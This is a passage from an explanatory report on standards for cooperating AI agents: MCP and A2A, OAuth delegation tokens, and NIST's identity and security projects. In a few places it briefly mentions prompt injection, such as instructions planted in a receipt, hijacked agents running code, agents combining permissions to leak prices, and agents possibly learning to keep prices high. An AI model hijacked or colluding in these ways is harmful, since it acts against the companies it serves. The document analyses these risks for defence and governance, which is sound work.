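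Researchers used FIPA's language, often through a free Java toolkit called JADE, but it never became a common way for businesses to connect their software. One problem was testing whether programs complied with it. In 1998, the agent researchers Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh argued that standards should not define messages by what a program privately believes or intends, because outsiders can't check it. A laboratory could confirm that a message had a valid "inform" label but had no general way to confirm that the sender believed the content. The requirement that senders believe what they say also suited cooperating agents better than sellers who bluff about their lowest price.

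Using the language also took a lot of work, because developers had to agree on ontologies and often had to write content in a logical language. Web services offered a simpler way to connect programs, and few companies at the time had agents that needed to negotiate. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered, though the lack of agents may have been enough on its own.

Language models remove part of the burden because they can interpret ordinary sentences without a logical language, so today's protocols mostly leave the meaning in the text. An A2A message has a field for the sender's role, client or agent, but no standard field for the kind of act, such as a request or a proposal, although task states provide some of that information.

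| FIPA act | Purpose | Closest match in A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask the receiver to do something | A message that starts a task, with the request in its content |
| Refuse | Decline to do it | The "rejected" state |
| Failure | Report that an attempt failed | The "failed" state |
| Inform | State that something is true | A message or artifact with no label for the act |
| Propose | Offer to do something on certain terms | No specific field |
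| Accept-proposal | Accept those terms | No specific field |

A2A can therefore record how work is going, but it has no standard way to mark a message as an offer or an acceptance, the steps a buyer and a seller most need to get right. An extension could add both labels and, unlike FIPA, define them by what each company has publicly committed to, as Singh recommended. A court or an auditor could then check those commitments against the message log.

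Even FIPA's labels would not have prevented the overspend. The label "propose" would identify $1,200 as an offer but not show whether it included tax. To specify that, the companies would need a shared vocabulary for prices, which someone would still have to write and persuade suppliers to use.

### Orchestration and group failure

Neither protocol standardises orchestration. Model Context Protocol leaves it to the host to keep servers easy to build. A2A covers each handoff separately. If the quote-gathering agent contacts ten suppliers, it creates up to ten tasks, and the buyer's software has to decide how long to wait, how to compare the quotes and what to do if two conflict.

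The A2A specification lists its goals as letting agents discover one another's capabilities, agree on formats, manage tasks and exchange information securely. Preventing group failures is not a listed goal, but some of MCP's rules help with it. Required limits on tool calls can slow down an agent stuck in a loop, and confirmation requests give a person a chance to notice a wrong total.

MCP also has a convention for attaching a tracking ID to each request. If a company's systems pass the ID along, its engineers can connect log entries from different servers and find where information went missing, which would help with silent failures like those described in the previous section. But they probably won't be able to trace a request through a supplier's systems, because A2A lets each company keep its internal steps private. Suppliers have good reason to want this privacy, since their agents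 may handle pricing rules and other customers' data. An investigator may therefore need both companies' records to explain a failure.

### From two companies to one foundation

Google gave up sole control of A2A within three months of launching it. The Linux Foundation (2025) announced the new A2A project on June 23, 2025. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as Google's partners in the project.

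MCP followed in December 2025, when the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation. According to Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI, and the payments company Block made the founding contributions. Besides MCP, these contributions included goose, a program for running agents, and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. The first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026, and the protocol moved to the new foundation on August 17.

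The Agentic AI Foundation has a governing board, a technical committee and working groups, and it recently added a "sandbox" phase for young projects. It hosts the protocols, but each project's maintainers do most of the technical work. MCP's core maintainers, for instance, decide which proposals enter the next version. The foundation's members are mainly companies, whereas ISO's are national standards bodies. In February it announced 97 new members, including JPMorgan Chase, American Express and Huawei (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

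Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that a neutral organization should host the protocol because competitors won't build on one that a rival controls, and notes that A2A's supporters include direct competitors. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) adds that putting the two protocols together could make it easier for companies to switch between AI providers.

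Some developers thought the move came too soon. One commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) objected that MCP was barely a year old and had not yet proved mature and stable. Later events partly support this concern. Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his own, is now wrong in its details, and MCP's July version broke software that relied on sessions.

MCP's maintainers have since tried to make changes easier to plan for. They now keep an outdated feature for at least 12 months before removing it. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets two releases a year, with the next due on March 30, 2027. At that rate, an ISO project on the usual 36-month track would span about six versions.

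Use has grown despite the changes. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's developer kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same kits repeatedly, so downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts organisations that support A2A, but that count doesn't show how many of them let their agents interact with unknown parties.

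The Agentic AI Foundation gives more specific examples. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that users can start messages and calls through them. Both cases involve more than one company, but the assistant and the app mostly work for the same user, so they provide little evidence of how A2A performs between a buyer and a seller.

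### What happened to the rivals

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) did much of what A2A does. It merged into A2A in August 2025, about five months after ACP launched, so a company choosing a protocol today has little reason to start with ACP.

AGNTCY is a wider set of software for finding agents, identifying them and carrying their messages. Cisco's research group Outshift launched it with partners in March 2025, and it moved to the Linux Foundation that July. It can work with A2A and MCP, so it only partly competes with them. The Agentic AI Foundation mentions it among several projects exploring how agents can find one another. A2A leaves much of this problem unsolved, because a buyer's agent can read a supplier's card only if it knows where the card is.

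The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project that began in China, is designed for an open network in which any agent can contact any other. It uses decentralised identifiers, which give an agent an identity without an account at a central company. It also has a layer in which two agents can negotiate, in ordinary language, which protocol to use for the rest of their conversation. This could help agents that share no format, but they could also misunderstand the format they negotiate. ANP has not attracted the support from large cloud companies that A2A has.

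### W3C, IEEE and the IETF

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the web's main standards. Its community groups, which anyone can join, also publish reports under the W3C name, but these are not W3C standards. ANP's founder helped start one such group, the AI Agent Protocol Community Group, in 2025. WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools directly to a visitor's agent, was also developed in a community group. For the work of either group to become a W3C standard, it would need a formal working group and approval by the consortium's members.

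Agent standards have a longer history at IEEE, the engineering association. FIPA joined the IEEE Computer Society as a standards committee in 2005, but its language still did not come into general use. IEEE later authorised P3394, a project on interfaces for agents built on large language models. The "P" marks a project rather than a published standard.

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical rules. The draft expires after six months unless its authors update it. An individual draft has no official standing, even though it appears on the IETF's website. A draft adopted by a working group has a file name that begins with "draft-ietf", but it still has to pass wider review before it can become a standard.

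Several engineers submitted individual drafts about agents in 2025. Jonathan Rosenberg and Cullen Jennings proposed a framework for comparing agent protocols, and another group proposed an Agent Name Service, a directory that would help agents find one another.

The older standards of these bodies currently matter more to agents than the new drafts. MCP's tracking IDs use a W3C format for following requests between systems. MCP and A2A can both run over HTTP, the IETF's standard for web traffic, and suppliers sign A2A agent cards with an IETF signature format. Both protocols rely heavily on OAuth for account access. This IETF framework lets a program act for a user without receiving the user's password. OAuth's designers had in mind a person approving an app's access, and chains of agents passing authority to one another strain that design.

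## How can an agent show who it is and whose authority it carries?

Before a supplier can rely on an order from the buyer's quote-gathering agent, it needs to know which agent sent the order (*identification*), whether the agent can prove its identity (*authentication*), what the agent may do (*authorisation*) and who gave it that authority (*delegation*). The supplier might be certain that it is dealing with the buyer's agent and still not know what that agent may do.

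Showing who it is can be harder for an agent than for a person. The OpenID Foundation maintains a widely used standard for logging in to one service with an account from another. In the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), one of its community groups points out that two agents running on the same model can behave very differently if they have different instructions. Current identity systems have no standard way to record that difference. An attacker could also replace an agent's model and leave its credentials in place. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends that agents with high-risk tasks prove they are running the approved code and model.

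### Shared passwords and long-lived keys

The quickest way to connect an agent to the company's bank is to give it the manager's password. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 27, 2026, that this has become common, although security staff have warned people for decades not to share passwords.

Suppose the purchasing agent and the payment agent both log in to the bank as the manager. After the $259,200 payment, the bank's log names the manager as the payer, so an investigator can't tell from it which of the three made the payment. The manager could also make a payment, then deny it and blame an agent. Security engineers call protection against such denials *non-repudiation*, and it matters most in areas such as finance and health care.

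The OpenID Foundation group reports cases from its members' work. Private equity firms had AI assistants read email and documents about planned mergers while logged in as the firms' partners. Insurance companies had agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases, the records attributed the agents' actions to people.

An API key, a fixed code that a program sends with each request, creates a similar problem. Anyone who has the key can use it, so it doesn't prove who is calling. It also usually gives access to everything the service offers. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If three agents share a key, the company can't block one without blocking the other two.

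A *token* is a credential that a company can limit to certain actions and a certain period. But many are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has them, so a long-lived token can be nearly as risky as a key. The OpenID Foundation group found a live system whose tokens lasted four months, and it recommends that tokens for most agent operations last minutes. With a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), the agent signs each request with its own private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

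On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines advise US agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, check and revoke tokens.

Asking the manager to approve every step is a poor substitute for limited credentials. Fisher and Galluzzo compare it to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person gives in. People who get too many requests from an agent start clicking "allow" without reading. The OpenID Foundation group recommends setting rules in advance instead. The laptop buyer's manager could allow any purchase within the budget from an approved supplier, and hear from the agent only about exceptions.

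### A separate token for each agent

With OAuth 2.0, the manager logs in to the company's *authorisation server* and approves the purchase, and the server issues a token to the purchasing agent. Many such tokens are JSON Web Tokens, a signed format whose fields are called *claims*.

The purchasing agent shouldn't pass its own token to the quote-gathering agent, because that agent could then use it to buy laptops. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, 2020) defines how a program can trade a token for a new one that suits the next service. The request can include the existing token, proof of which agent will act next, and the name of the service that agent will contact. The server that receives the request issues the new token if its rules allow the handoff.

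The tokens for the laptop purchase might contain the following, assuming that the supplier and the bank accept tokens from the buyer's server.

| Content | Purchasing agent | Quote-gathering agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on behalf of (`sub`) | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| Current actor (`act`) | Purchasing agent | Quote-gathering agent | Payment agent |
| Earlier actor | None | Purchasing agent | Purchasing agent |
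| Valid at (`aud`) | The company's purchasing system | One supplier's sales agent | The bank's payment interface |
| Permission | Arrange the purchase of 200 laptops for at most $240,000 | Request a quote for 200 laptops | Pay the chosen supplier once, up to $240,000 |
| Expires after (`exp`) | Five days | One hour | Ten minutes |

The quote-gathering agent needs a new token for each supplier. The agent has no right to spend, so these tokens don't include the $240,000 ceiling, and a seller can't learn the figure from them.

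A traditional OAuth token describes permissions with short labels called *scopes*, such as "payments". A scope can't easily specify a particular supplier and amount. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) add separate fields for details such as the type of action, the payee and the limit. The bank and the buyer have to agree beforehand on what the fields mean.

These details could have stopped the $19,200 overspend. If the payment token had a $240,000 limit and the bank enforced it, the bank would refuse to pay $259,200. If the token had only a "payments" scope, the payment would go through. Even with the limit, if the purchasing agent had already accepted the supplier's offer, the company might owe money that its payment agent has no authority to pay.

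Nothing in the token prevents the payment agent from using it twice. The bank has to store the token's ID and reject it the second time. This would also prevent a duplicate payment if a connection broke and the agent sent the payment again with the same token.

RFC 8693 largely lets the server decide how much authority a new token carries, so a badly configured server could give the payment agent all the authority the purchasing agent has. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes stricter rules. An agent must never receive more authority than whoever delegated to it, and authority should shrink at each handoff. A company should also limit the number of handoffs, and when it cancels one delegation, it should cancel every delegation that followed from it.

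### What the chain can and can't control

A token can record earlier actors by placing one `act` claim inside another. The payment agent's token would include this:

```json
{
  "sub": "manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the payment agent as the current actor, and the inner one shows that the purchasing agent acted before it. Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, since earlier actors are listed only for information.

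If the bank follows the RFC, it therefore can't reject a payment on the grounds that the purchasing agent appears in the payment's history. If the buyer discovers that someone has compromised the purchasing agent, the buyer's authorisation server has to stop issuing tokens based on that agent's authority and cancel the existing ones. If the cancellation doesn't reach the bank, a payment token that lasts ten minutes limits the damage much better than one that lasts four months.

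The chain is still useful to an investigator, but only if it is accurate. The authorisation server signs the token as a whole, and RFC 8693 doesn't require each agent in the chain to sign separately, so the bank has to trust that the server recorded the handoffs correctly.

Two individual Internet-Drafts propose ways to strengthen this part of OAuth. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors over several exchanges. They define six ways to do it, including some that disclose the whole chain and others that disclose only part of it or only the current actor. A buyer might prefer partial disclosure when the supplier doesn't need to know which manager is buying. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) addresses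 the lack of a consistent way, across different kinds of token, to describe who is acting for whom and whether an actor is a person or an agent.

### Identifying software and checking permissions

The authorisation server must verify that a request for the payment agent's token comes from the payment agent. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) gives each running program, or *workload*, a cryptographic identity. SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, checks properties of the workload, such as where it is running, before issuing a short-lived identity document. The payment agent can then prove its identity without a stored password. SPIFFE doesn't show that the manager asked for anything, so the agent still needs an OAuth token for that.

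Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is an IETF effort that builds on SPIFFE and OAuth. It is meant to let workloads identify themselves consistently when a request crosses several systems, for example when the purchasing agent runs with one cloud provider and the payment agent with another.

A request may also pass through many programs inside one company. A payment, for example, might go through a budget check, a fraud check and the accounting system before it leaves the buyer. *Transaction Tokens*, from the IETF's OAuth group, are short-lived tokens that carry the details of the original request to each of these programs, so that a program in the middle can't replace the payee unnoticed. According to NIST, they should also help narrow authority as it passes along. In March, the OpenID Foundation group wrote that few systems had implemented them.

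AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification, separates the program that enforces a rule from the one that decides what the rule allows. When the payment agent tries to pay, a gateway can query a central policy service to check whether this agent may make this payment under these conditions. AuthZEN standardises the query and the response, so a company can change its policy in one place without rewriting every tool, though it still has to write that policy itself.

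### NIST's concept paper

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products to show how companies can apply security standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a project for agents and invited comments from February 5 to April 2.

Their questions fall into six groups:

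- The *general* questions ask how companies use agents, and how agents differ from other software.
- On *identification*, the paper asks whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations.
- On *authentication*, it asks what counts as strong proof of an agent's identity and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.
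- On *authorisation*, it asks how an agent can prove its authority and convey what it intends to do. It also asks how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.
- On *auditing*, it asks how to keep records that nobody can alter and that connect an agent's actions to a person's approval.
- On *prompt injection*, the planting of hostile instructions in text an agent reads, it asks how to prevent attacks and how to limit the damage when one succeeds.

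One of the authorisation questions in the paper is how a system should decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several documents. The user may have permission to see each document, but the combination could reveal something more sensitive.

The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, where the operator has more control. Possible use cases are office work, security analysis and software development. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, SCIM (for creating and removing accounts across systems) and Next Generation Access Control (for detailed access rules). The first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would cover the buyer's own agents but not an unknown supplier's sales agent, which a later phase might cover.

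The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November 10 conference session. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and now invites feedback continuously instead of setting a deadline. The page still describes the project as a potential one and lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". Meanwhile, NIST is publishing a series of blog posts on the subject. The post *Back to the Future* drew on the comments, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on October 27.

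The OpenID Foundation group's response to a separate NIST request about agent security covers many of the same questions. Its most important recommendation is that agents should have their own identities and never borrow a person's. It also raises a problem that doesn't arise in the simple laptop example. Suppose an agent serves a chat channel with twelve members who have different access rights. OAuth is designed for one person giving access to one program, so it has no rule for whose permissions apply. Using only the permissions all twelve share would be safest, but a single member with little access could make the agent nearly useless.

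### Crossing company boundaries

Every service inside the buyer's company can trust the same authorisation server, but the supplier doesn't have the same reason to trust it. A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key issued the token. The supplier also has to know that the key belongs to the buyer and that both companies mean the same thing by "request a quote".

The supplier's agent may then ask a delivery company's agent to reserve a truck. The delivery company may see only a request from the supplier's agent, with no sign of the buyer or the manager. The OpenID Foundation group describes authentication across organisations as unsolved. Companies either require new credentials at every boundary, which slows the work, or extend trust too widely.

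The group suggests a shared system for deciding whom to trust, possibly built with OpenID Federation. A *trust anchor*, perhaps an industry association, would vouch for the organisations in the system. The buyer would publish signed information about its authorisation server, including the keys it uses. The supplier's software would then follow a chain of signed statements from the buyer to an anchor that the supplier already trusts. The anchor could also restrict what the buyer's server may issue. The buyer could replace its keys without contacting every supplier.

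This would save the supplier from making a separate arrangement with each customer. The supplier could verify that the buyer's server is genuine, but would still depend on the buyer to give its agents the right permissions. The companies would also need to agree on an anchor, and someone would have to run it and decide whom to admit.

The Coalition for Secure AI describes two ways to handle outside agents. A company can register them in advance, which gives stronger guarantees but takes more work, or it can check short-lived credentials with each request and give unfamiliar agents very limited access. A supplier could combine the two by letting any agent with valid credentials ask for a price but accepting large orders only from registered ones.

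### Extend the existing standards or replace them?

NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI want to build on existing identity systems. Companies already run authorisation servers and have staff who understand them, and both MCP and A2A use OAuth. Many of the problems that Fisher and Galluzzo describe, such as shared passwords and permanent keys, arise because companies don't use existing standards, and a new standard wouldn't help a company that skips security to deploy an agent quickly.

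SpruceID, a company that builds digital credentials, sees larger gaps. Its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) argues that OAuth, SPIFFE and related standards don't fully handle delegation chains or let an agent carry authority from one organisation to another and prove it offline. It also objects that having a person approve a new OAuth connection for each interaction takes too much effort. It recommends *verifiable credentials*, signed statements that an agent keeps in a digital wallet. The quote-gathering agent could show every supplier the same signed statement authorising it to request quotes for the buyer.

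A service can check many signed OAuth tokens, like verifiable credentials, without contacting the server that issued them, so the difference between the two is smaller than it may appear. The main advantage of a verifiable credential is that it can work in many places, but that also makes it harder to cancel, because every supplier has to find out that it is no longer valid. SpruceID supports published lists of cancelled credentials, but a supplier that works offline may have an old list.

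SpruceID presents its approach as an addition to OAuth and asks the NCCoE to test the two side by side for security, scalability and operating effort. Such a test would be valuable because much of the case for new designs comes from companies that sell them.

Some commenters on NIST's post want a more thorough change. One from Hushmesh, a company developing its own identity system, argues that anyone who trusts an agent also has to trust its operator's staff, computers and key management. These dependencies add up when agents from several organisations work together, and the commenter believes existing standards leave too many of them unverified. Another commenter says identity systems can't simply be extended to agents, because permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. This is correct, but verifiable credentials have the same limitation.

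The case for extending existing standards is strong for agents within one company but less clear for agents that work across companies. The first phase of the NCCoE project wouldn't resolve that uncertainty because it leaves out untrusted external agents.

### When every permission is correct

A group of agents can cause harm without any of them exceeding its authority. The Gradient Institute's inventory agent had permission to place each of its $9,999 orders. In the Magentic Marketplace experiments, agents that accepted the first offer were allowed to buy from that seller. Tokens would have identified these agents and recorded who authorised them, but would not have stopped the purchases.

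Agents can also combine their permissions by passing data or requests to one another, and together do something that neither could do alone. The Coalition for Secure AI lists this as a threat. Suppose a contracts agent can read the prices that the buyer pays its current suppliers but can't contact outsiders, while a quote-gathering agent can contact outsiders but can't open the contracts. If the contracts agent sends the quote-gathering agent a summary that includes those prices, the quote-gathering agent could reveal them to a competing supplier. Each agent would have used only the access it had, so checking their permissions separately would find nothing wrong. To prevent the leak, the company would have to track where the information came from and restrict what agents can pass on. The NCCoE paper lists tracking data sources as an area of interest.

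Spending limits have the same weakness. If two managers each tell an agent to buy laptops for the same 200 new employees, both purchases can stay under $240,000 and the company will end up with 400 laptops. A policy service could catch this if it kept a running total for the whole company and checked each purchase against the number of laptops needed. AuthZEN could carry the request to that service, but someone would have to think of the rule first. There may be no one who can keep such a total across competing companies. If agents for fifty buyers read the same report of a shortage and all rush to order from the same supplier, their orders can together cause the shortage even if each one is properly authorised.

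## What is NIST doing about agents?

NIST has several projects relevant to agents, including its identity project. The agency is part of the US Department of Commerce and doesn't regulate companies. It mostly does research, publishes voluntary guidance and supports standards that other organisations write.

Companies may still have commercial reasons to follow the guidance. Digital Health Insights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025) notes that earlier NIST security controls became de facto standards in finance, health care and defence contracting. The new AI overlays could likewise affect what federal agencies require of suppliers. If the laptop buyer sells to the government, it might one day have to apply the agent overlay to keep a contract.

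### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre's partners in the initiative include NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation (NSF). NIST's launch statement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, gives a largely commercial reason for the initiative: if people can't rely on agents, and agents can't work with one another and with other software, the market may fragment and fewer companies will adopt them.

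NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three pillars:

- *Industry-led standards.* NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform the companies that draft new ones. It also wants the United States to keep a leading role in international standards bodies.
- *Community-led protocols.* NIST tries to identify and reduce barriers to agent protocols that work together. NSF funds the development and security of open-source software, including software for agent protocols.
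- *Research.* NIST studies how agents can prove their identity to people and to other agents. It also develops security evaluations, which could inform protocol designers and help consumers compare products.

Most of what NIST has published since then belongs under research. When the initiative began, CAISI was already asking the public for information on agent security, with responses due by March 9. The OpenID Foundation group wrote about credentials in its response. FDD (2026), a response from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, argues that agents differ from other AI applications in their capacity to act on their own, whatever model they run on. An attacker can target the agent as well as the systems around it, and the institute concludes that existing frameworks don't fully address the resulting risks to national security.

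The identity project has moved slowly but publicly, from the February concept paper to Booth's blog post in October. There is less public record of the sector listening sessions. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* invited organisations in health care, financial services and education to virtual workshops, which were due to begin in April. According to MeriTalk's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Input on Barriers to AI Adoption*, the centre wanted examples of successful and unsuccessful projects, and details of how organisations buy, evaluate and integrate AI systems. NIST doesn't seem to have published any findings. That is a pity, because most evidence on group failure comes from laboratories, and a hospital's account of a failed project could be more useful than another simulation.

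Meta Intelligence, a technology website, reports that NIST plans to release an interoperability profile in the last quarter of 2026, with MCP and A2A as its baselines. The profile would specify how to use existing protocols so that agents from different companies can work together. This report is doubtful because NIST's launch statement and its February page on the initiative don't mention a profile or either protocol. The website also gives the initiative's three pillars as interoperability, security, and testing and evaluation, which doesn't match NIST's list.

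### How an overlay adapts a security control

The most detailed NIST project that covers groups of agents is older than the initiative. It starts from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The current edition, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), addresses attacks as well as accidents such as human error and natural disasters. Each control is a general requirement that could apply to a payroll system or an AI agent. Some have blanks for an organisation to fill in, such as how often to perform a check. NIST also publishes *baselines*, which are starting sets of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

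An overlay can add controls to a baseline or remove them, change their wording, explain how they apply to a particular technology and fill in values they leave blank. NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of an overlay's suggestions as they like.

In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the first overlay, for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things. One use case is software that screens job applicants. The control RA-05 requires organisations to scan their systems for vulnerabilities but lets them choose how often. The outline suggests scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at further intervals based on the risk. It also advises scanning parts that an ordinary scan might miss, such as machine learning libraries.

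The outline covers 11 controls in this way. Five are already in the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes the organisation has in place, and six are additions. The outline adds an explanation to each control and fills in the blank in RA-05, but it doesn't change what the controls themselves require. A company that already uses the catalogue would find most of this familiar, so an overlay should be easy to adopt.

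To choose the controls, NIST takes each attack in its own taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, matches it to controls that could prevent it or limit the damage, and tailors those controls to the use case. All 11 examples list the attacks they address by number. This method could easily miss harms that involve no attacker, such as the laptop buyer overspending by $19,200, because they have no attack number.

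### Agents come last

NIST (2025) announced the overlay project on August 14, 2025, with a concept paper that proposed separate overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems. The agency hoped to publish the first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In the January outline, NIST moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, which ended on June 30, 2026. It also combined the two agent overlays into one volume, IR 8605D, which it planned to release last, after the volumes on predictive AI, generative AI and controls for AI developers. NIST intends to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it has the resources.

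In early December, five months after the June target, NIST's project page still had only the predictive AI outline. Combining the two agent overlays makes some sense, since a company needs to secure each agent in a group much as it would secure one that works alone. The risk is that the combined document will cover problems between agents in only a few pages at the end.

NIST expects the agents in a multi-agent system to cooperate with limited human supervision. The concept paper gives the example of agents that handle employees' expense claims, according to a summary by Anton Abaya of the security company Pellera Technologies. The agents extract data from receipts, check the claims against company policy and send approved claims for payment.

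NIST hasn't published a list of controls for this use case, but the predictive AI outline names several that would suit it. The table shows how they might apply if a separate agent handled each of the three steps.

| Control | General requirement | Possible use with the expense agents |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Give people and programs only the access their tasks need | The agent that reads receipts can't approve or pay claims |
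| AU-02, Event Logging | Decide which events to record | Record the amount that each agent receives and passes on |
| CA-03, Information Exchange | Approve and document exchanges with other systems | Agree on how a travel agency's software sends in its invoices |
| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Analyse changes before making them | Before giving the policy-checking agent a new model, find out how the other two agents will be affected |
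| SI-04, System Monitoring | Watch for attacks and unauthorised activity | Alert staff if the number of approvals suddenly rises |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Check that inputs are valid | Reject a claim that doesn't state a currency |
| SI-17, Fail-Safe Procedures | Put the system in a safe state when something fails | Stop payments while the policy-checking agent is down |

Several of these controls would help even without an attacker. Suppose the first agent reads a 9,000-yen dinner bill as $9,000. Least privilege wouldn't catch the mistake, because every agent would be using only the access it needs. Input validation might catch it if it required a currency code and compared that code with the receipt. Whoever applies a general control has to supply details like this one, or like the missing tax field in the laptop purchase.

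The catalogue's controls apply to systems, which is a clear advantage for groups of agents. A company can treat all three expense agents as a single system, and an auditor can then ask for evidence about how they behave together. The outline for predictive AI is narrower because it assigns each control to stages in a model's life (training, deployment and maintenance). The agent volume will need other stages as well, because a company can change how a group behaves by adding an agent or rerouting work, without changing any model.

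### A new edition of the attack taxonomy

The overlays start from NIST's list of attacks, so the list's coverage of agents matters. On November 9, NIST (2026) announced a draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102e2026, and invited comments until December 18. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning they target and when they happen in the system's life. It also covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the expense example, an employee who planted instructions in a receipt would be attacking a system already in use, probably to get a false claim paid. The employee would need to be able to submit a file but might know nothing about the model.

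This edition focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks on agentic systems alongside the general index of attacks on AI. In a 2025 presentation, Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, had treated agents mainly as an extension of generative AI, open to the same categories of attack, such as prompt injection, but with additional risks because they could use tools. Someone who hijacked an agent might be able to run code or steal data from the systems around it. Vassilev also described security research on agents as being in its early stages. The separate index is a sign that NIST now considers attacks on agents a subject of their own.

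NIST wants the taxonomy to provide a common language for later standards and guides, and the index should also help with this by letting their writers refer to a specific attack on agents. The overlay for agents could use the index in the same way, though the overlay project's page still names the 2025 edition as its source. The draft may change after the comment period, so citations of its current categories may need updating.

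In October 2026, NIST published a related document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. The document is voluntary, and its scope includes systems of several sub-agents.

### Orchestration, communication and group failure

NIST's work so far gives companies little help with orchestration. Its description of the multi-agent use case mentions that agents coordinate, but it has not yet published advice on how an orchestrator should divide a task, what it should pass on with each assignment, or when it should go back to a person. The principle of least privilege is indirectly relevant, because limiting each agent to the access its own task needs requires someone to decide where one task ends and the next begins.

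NIST has chosen to support others' communication protocols rather than write its own, which is sensible given how widely companies already use MCP and A2A. Its own work is mostly about identity, so two companies' agents could still disagree about whether "$1,200" includes tax. NIST could help under the second pillar by identifying the terms that agents most often misunderstand, since it has promised to look for barriers that keep agents from working together.

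Group failure is the least developed of the three. Abaya writes that multi-agent systems add risks from emergent behaviour and cascading failures, and expects the overlay to include controls for communication between agents and for monitoring the whole system. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the concept paper rather than from Abaya, and NIST's short description of the use case doesn't mention such failures. The attack taxonomy covers a compromised agent, but its categories don't easily fit three uncompromised agents that settle on a wrong answer too early, or several suppliers' agents that learn to keep prices high.

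### Is security the right place to start?

The launch statement named reliability and interoperability as conditions for the adoption of agents, but most of NIST's published documents are about security and identity. This arguably leaves out much of what goes wrong. With no attacker involved, agents in the Magentic Marketplace experiments favoured the first offer, and Pitre and colleagues' debating agents reached wrong answers.

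The overlays aim to protect *confidentiality*, *integrity* and *availability*, the traditional goals of computer security. In the laptop purchase, the company could have achieved all three and still overspent, because the agents understood the price differently. The supplier never learned the $240,000 ceiling, so it stayed confidential. The price reached every agent exactly as the supplier sent it, so its integrity was intact. All the agents were available throughout.

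Starting with security was practical because NIST could build on a catalogue that many companies already apply. Group failures have no comparable catalogue or even an agreed classification. If NIST had waited for one, companies would have connected agents to their bank accounts in the meantime with no overlay on the way.

Security measures can also limit harm whatever its cause. A spending limit enforced by the bank works the same way whether a criminal or a misunderstanding about tax has raised the total. Other safeguards depend on security. An investigator can't learn much from a log that a compromised agent could alter, and a successful test of four agents provides little assurance if an outsider can change their instructions the next day. Better interoperability makes security more urgent, because an agent that can communicate with any supplier can also receive malicious messages from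 any of them.

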